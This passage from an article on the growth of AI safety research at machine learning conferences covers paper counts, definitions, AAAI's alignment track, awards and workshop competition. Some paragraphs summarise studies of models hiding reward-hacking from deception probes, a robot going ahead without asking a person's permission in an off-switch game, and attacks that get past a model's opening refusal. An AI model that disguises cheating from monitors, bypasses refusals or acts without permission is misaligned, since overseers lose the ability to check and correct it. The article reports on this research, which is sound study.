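The second pass is the weaker step. A different language model agreed with 85% of its decisions to keep or drop a paper, but most candidates pass, so two models would often agree by chance. One of the study's authors checked 34 disagreements by hand and sided with the original labels in 29. The trend would hold even if the yearly totals were off by a fair margin.

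About 97% of the safety papers appeared at the machine learning and language-processing conferences, and 63 appeared at the three ethics conferences. By 2025 safety papers outnumbered ethics papers, 1,282 to 1,213.

These counts include only accepted papers. If safety submissions grew as fast as acceptances, a safety paper was as likely to be accepted in 2025 as in 2020, and reviewers had not become more receptive to safety work.

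### How the definition changes the total

Silva counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems as safety research, and put robustness research on image classifiers under reliability. By that rule, most of the 14 papers on adversarial examples at Safe ML in 2019 would not count as safety papers, nor would many of the 53 robustness posters at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop.

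Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety in their study of co-authorship, and 1,882 of their safety papers also appear in Silva's collection. In a first pass, Silva classified only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and the rest as ethics. Under the broader definition, the main tracks were probably already publishing many safety papers in 2020, and the growth since then would look much less dramatic.

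The count under the narrow definition also partly reflects the spread of language models, because the definition classes attacks on language models as safety but attacks on image classifiers as reliability. If someone studied doctored images in 2020 and jailbreaks in 2025, only the later work would count as safety, though it was much the same kind of research.

Three subjects make up 72% of the 2,182 papers: interpretability (761), red-teaming (422), which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and alignment training (398). More theoretical subjects hardly grew. Silva's percentages imply that papers on agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents behave, rose only from six in 2020 to eight in 2025, while the conferences nearly tripled in size. Vanessa Kosoy's paper on traps, from Safe ML, is an example of work on agent foundations.

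Silva also found only 28 papers on scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its developers. That is few for the dangers that safety advocates talk about most. The count is low partly because the method assigns each paper one main subject, so a paper on detecting deception from a model's internal activity could easily count as interpretability. Researchers in these areas may also publish on their employers' websites and never submit to a conference, and the count doesn't distinguish between papers that were never submitted and papers that were rejected.

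### Subject areas, position papers and benchmarks

Authors submitting to a main track choose a subject area, which helps the conference find suitable reviewers. ICLR's list for 2023 already gave safety as an example. Its 2026 list included "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy", and the corresponding area on the submission form also named alignment. ICML put safety under trustworthy machine learning, alongside robustness and interpretability. NeurIPS named neither safety nor alignment in its 2026 list, and the nearest entry was "Socio-technical aspects of AI". That list is not exhaustive, so authors can still submit safety papers to NeurIPS.

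NeurIPS made a different change that could help speculative work. In 2026 it asked main-track authors to choose a contribution type, and one option, "Concept & Feasibility", is for very novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper (NeurIPS, 2026). Many alignment proposals fit that description, but it is too early to say whether reviewers treat them differently as a result.

ICML opened a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025 with what NeurIPS (2025) called a pilot. NeurIPS asks reviewers whether a position is compelling and deserves more exposure, even if they disagree with it. Both tracks have taken safety papers:

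- *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* was on the list of papers that ELLIS Institute Tübingen presented at ICML 2026.
- *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, by Hua Shen and co-authors, appeared in the NeurIPS track in 2025. It argues that people also need help in understanding and adapting to AI. Sui, Alquier and colleagues, in *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, list a workshop on the same subject that April.

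The NeurIPS position paper track received 657 submissions in 2025, according to *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025). After early rejections and withdrawals, 496 remained, and the chairs accepted 40 of them, about 8%, compared with just under 25% in the main track. Decisions also came late enough that some authors missed deadlines elsewhere, as NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged when it promised more consistent acceptance rates across its tracks. The low acceptance rate matters more now that arXiv requires position papers to have been accepted by a journal or conference.

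Since 2021, NeurIPS has also had a datasets and benchmarks track, now called evaluations and datasets. The situational awareness benchmark that began as a SoLaR workshop paper was accepted to this track in 2024. Silva's study excluded the track, so its totals omit many tests of dangerous or dishonest behaviour.

### AAAI's alignment track

AAAI has gone furthest. It held its first safety track at its February 2023 conference. The *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* covers uncertainty, verification, anomalies and safe control, and doesn't mention alignment. AAAI widened the title to "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" for 2024. For 2025 it ran a track on AI alignment instead, with topics that included overseeing increasingly capable systems and controlling superintelligence. AAAI wanted these problems to be "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

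Reviewers for the AAAI track judge whether a paper addresses a central problem of alignment and engages with earlier alignment research, as well as its novelty and evaluation. These criteria give reviewers an agreed way to judge such papers, which main-track reviewers had largely lacked. Authors have to commit to one track, however, because AAAI does not transfer papers between this track and the main one.

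The proceedings contain 66 papers from the track in 2025, according to AAAI's contents list (2025), and 106 in 2026, according to dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), an increase of about 60%. The number of papers under review in AAAI's main track nearly doubled over the same period, to roughly 23,000 by AAAI's count. Some of the track's papers are not about alignment in the usual sense, such as one in 2025 on exam questions written with the help of AI and one in 2026 on diagnosing skin cancer.

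*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and four co-authors, would suit any alignment workshop. In earlier versions of the game, a robot that is unsure what a person wants does best to let the person switch it off, because the person knows better. Garber and colleagues gave the robot information that the person lacks. For example, only the robot might be able to see that a program will run safely on the user's computer. If it asks for permission, the user may refuse by mistake, so a robot that shares the user's goals exactly will sometimes go ahead without asking.

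Several people from the safety workshops have taken part in this track. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who had argued at the 2022 workshop that the reward hypothesis was false, published a paper on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Some of the team behind the attack on KataGo published *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who spoke on value alignment at Safe ML, has helped to chair the track from the start. AAAI (2026) dropped superintelligence as a separate topic for 2027 and added oversight of AI systems that do AI research.

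### Awards for safety papers

Safety papers have also won prizes at the main conferences. In 2025 ICLR gave one of its outstanding paper awards to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and co-authors. They showed that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer, so an attacker who gets the model past an opening refusal can often obtain the rest of the answer.

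*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* won an outstanding position paper award at ICML 2025. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) also lists *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, which is about measuring a model's uncertainty in high-stakes uses and is a safety paper only under a broad definition.

Mohammad Taufeeque and three co-authors received an honourable mention at ICML 2026 for the alignment paper *The Obfuscation Atlas*. They trained language models on coding tasks where the models could cheat, while using a linear probe to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. ICLR had rejected the original paper on linear probes for its conference track nine years earlier.

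Training against such a detector could teach a model to hide its cheating by changing its internal activity or what it writes. Taufeeque and colleagues proved that the usual training method puts no direct pressure on a model to disguise its internal activity. In their experiments, a strong penalty for being caught reduced the problem when combined with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* that the award committee found the talk of honesty and deception somewhat anthropomorphic but the problem important. The programme chairs had deliberately drawn the 53 initial candidates from all eight of the conference's subject areas, which would have helped any field with fewer papers.

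The outstanding position paper that year was *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann. They argued that authorities could use alignment methods to control what models tell people. The award to a paper criticising alignment research is a sign that ICML now regards such research as part of machine learning.

### Competition for workshop slots

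While main tracks accepted more safety papers, it became harder to get a workshop proposal accepted. In 2022, NeurIPS accepted well over half of the workshop proposals it received (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*). By 2026, it was accepting fewer than one in four.

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
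| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |

NeurIPS has more workshops than it did, spread over three cities, but the number of proposals has grown much faster than the space for them. At ICLR, by contrast, a proposal has a better chance than it had in 2024, because the conference doubled its workshop slots in 2025 by adding a second day and accepted the same number of workshops in 2026.

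ICML said its chairs first reduced the 247 workshop proposals to about 70 by removing any with a shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers. The chairs believed all 70 would have made great workshops. They then grouped the 70 by topic, compared similar ones side by side, and chose partly by their own scientific taste. At least 60 of the original proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title, and the chairs accepted only a handful of those.

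### The safety workshops of 2026

Judging by their titles, 14 of the 102 workshops at NeurIPS 2026 and 10 of the 44 at ICML 2026 are related to safety, not counting those purely about privacy. By the same criteria, about six of the 63 workshops at NeurIPS 2022 were related to safety.

| Subject | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Agents in the Wild (third edition); Who Verifies the Agents? | Agents in the Wild (second edition); Failure Modes in Agentic AI |
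| Alignment | Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems; PALM (personalised, aligned memory) | Pluralistic Alignment |
| Security | Foundations of Language Model Security; SaTQuML (quantum machine learning) | – |
| Trust and evaluation | Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Can We Trust the Judge?; Trustworthy AI for Good | Trustworthy AI for Good; Impact of Memorization on Trustworthy Foundation Models; Philosophy Meets Machine Learning |
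| Interpretability | Interpretability as a Science; Interpreting Agent Behavior; XAI4Science; Interpretability for Discovery | Mechanistic Interpretability; Compositional Learning |
| Other | Child Safety in AI | Technical AI Governance Research; Epistemic Intelligence in Machine Learning |

The 2022 safety workshop accepted work on any kind of model in four broad areas, and a large part of its programme was about fooling classifiers. Neither 2026 list has a workshop on safety in general or robustness in general. Most of the newer workshops concern language models and the agents built from them, and several deal with one narrow problem, such as whether a model can be trusted to grade another model's answers. ICML now has a workshop on governance, which few posters covered in 2022.

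The nearest successor is Trustworthy AI for Good, which was accepted at both conferences. AI4GOOD's *ICML 2026 Workshop* invites work on red-teaming, monitoring, alignment and robustness, and aims to connect safety researchers with people in policy and AI for social good. Agents in the Wild had editions at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS within a single year. Dawn Song, an organiser of the 2022 workshop, is also an organiser of the ICLR edition.

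The selection process may have encouraged the split. In 2022, Sedghi and colleagues listed "going too big and broad" among the common faults of proposals, and when chairs compare similar proposals, one for a general safety workshop overlaps with nearly all the others. The split disadvantages papers without an obvious niche. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* appeared at the 2022 workshop, but it would not fit easily under any title on the NeurIPS 2026 list.

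### Did the workshops open the main tracks?

The workshops may have opened the main tracks to safety papers by building an audience for safety research, training reviewers and future chairs, and gradually making the field respectable. Another possible explanation is the spread of language models. On this view, once hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots, controlling how chatbots behaved became an ordinary engineering problem, and the main tracks would have published papers on it even without the workshops.

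The timing suggests that language models, rather than workshops, drove the increase. Safety workshops had met at NeurIPS since 2016, yet by Silva's count safety was still only 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023. The share then more than quadrupled in two years. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and few papers that it prompted could have been ready for conferences before late 2023 or 2024, which is when the jump begins. The papers' subjects also fit this explanation, since growth was greatest in attacks on language models and methods of constraining them, while agent foundations, which has little to do with chatbots, stayed level.

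AAAI offers the best evidence that workshops helped bring safety papers into the main tracks. The SafeAI workshop had met at AAAI every year since 2019 when the conference introduced its first safety track in 2023. SafeAI received 48 submissions that year and accepted 17 full papers and 11 posters. AAAI must have planned the track before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot boom can't explain it. But the track covered robustness and verification, which main tracks already accepted. The alignment track came two years later, well into the boom.

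The speakers' careers are harder to interpret. Hadfield-Menell spoke at Safe ML and later chaired AAAI's track, and Sharon Li spoke at the 2022 workshop and later became a programme chair of ICML 2026. Both were serious researchers, so the conferences might have chosen them anyway, and the workshops may have invited them for the same reason.

Both explanations could also be true, for different papers. Language models may account for most of the roughly one thousand extra papers a year, while workshops may explain why a smaller number of people already knew the alignment literature when demand for safety research grew. Language models seem to be the larger cause on current evidence.

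Researchers could use ICLR's public archive to test whether accepted alignment papers grew in number because reviewers' attitudes changed or because more people submitted them. They would need to classify rejected papers as well as accepted ones, year by year, and compare the acceptance rate for alignment papers with the rate for other papers that had similar review scores or came from similar authors. A rate that was lower before 2023 and then caught up would mean that attitudes changed, while a similar rate throughout would mean that the growth came from more people submitting. Alignment papers that involve no language model would be especially informative, because the popularity of chatbots is less likely to have swayed reviewers in their favour.

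A second test could use the records of ICML's workshop chairs, who turned down roughly 26 proposals that they thought good enough, mainly for lack of room. If workshops help a subject into the main track, the number of papers on accepted subjects should grow faster over the next few years than the number on narrowly rejected ones. A single year has too few safety proposals for this test, so researchers would need shortlists from several conferences. They would also have to account for the chairs' judgment, since chairs who can spot a rising subject will tend to accept subjects that would have grown anyway.
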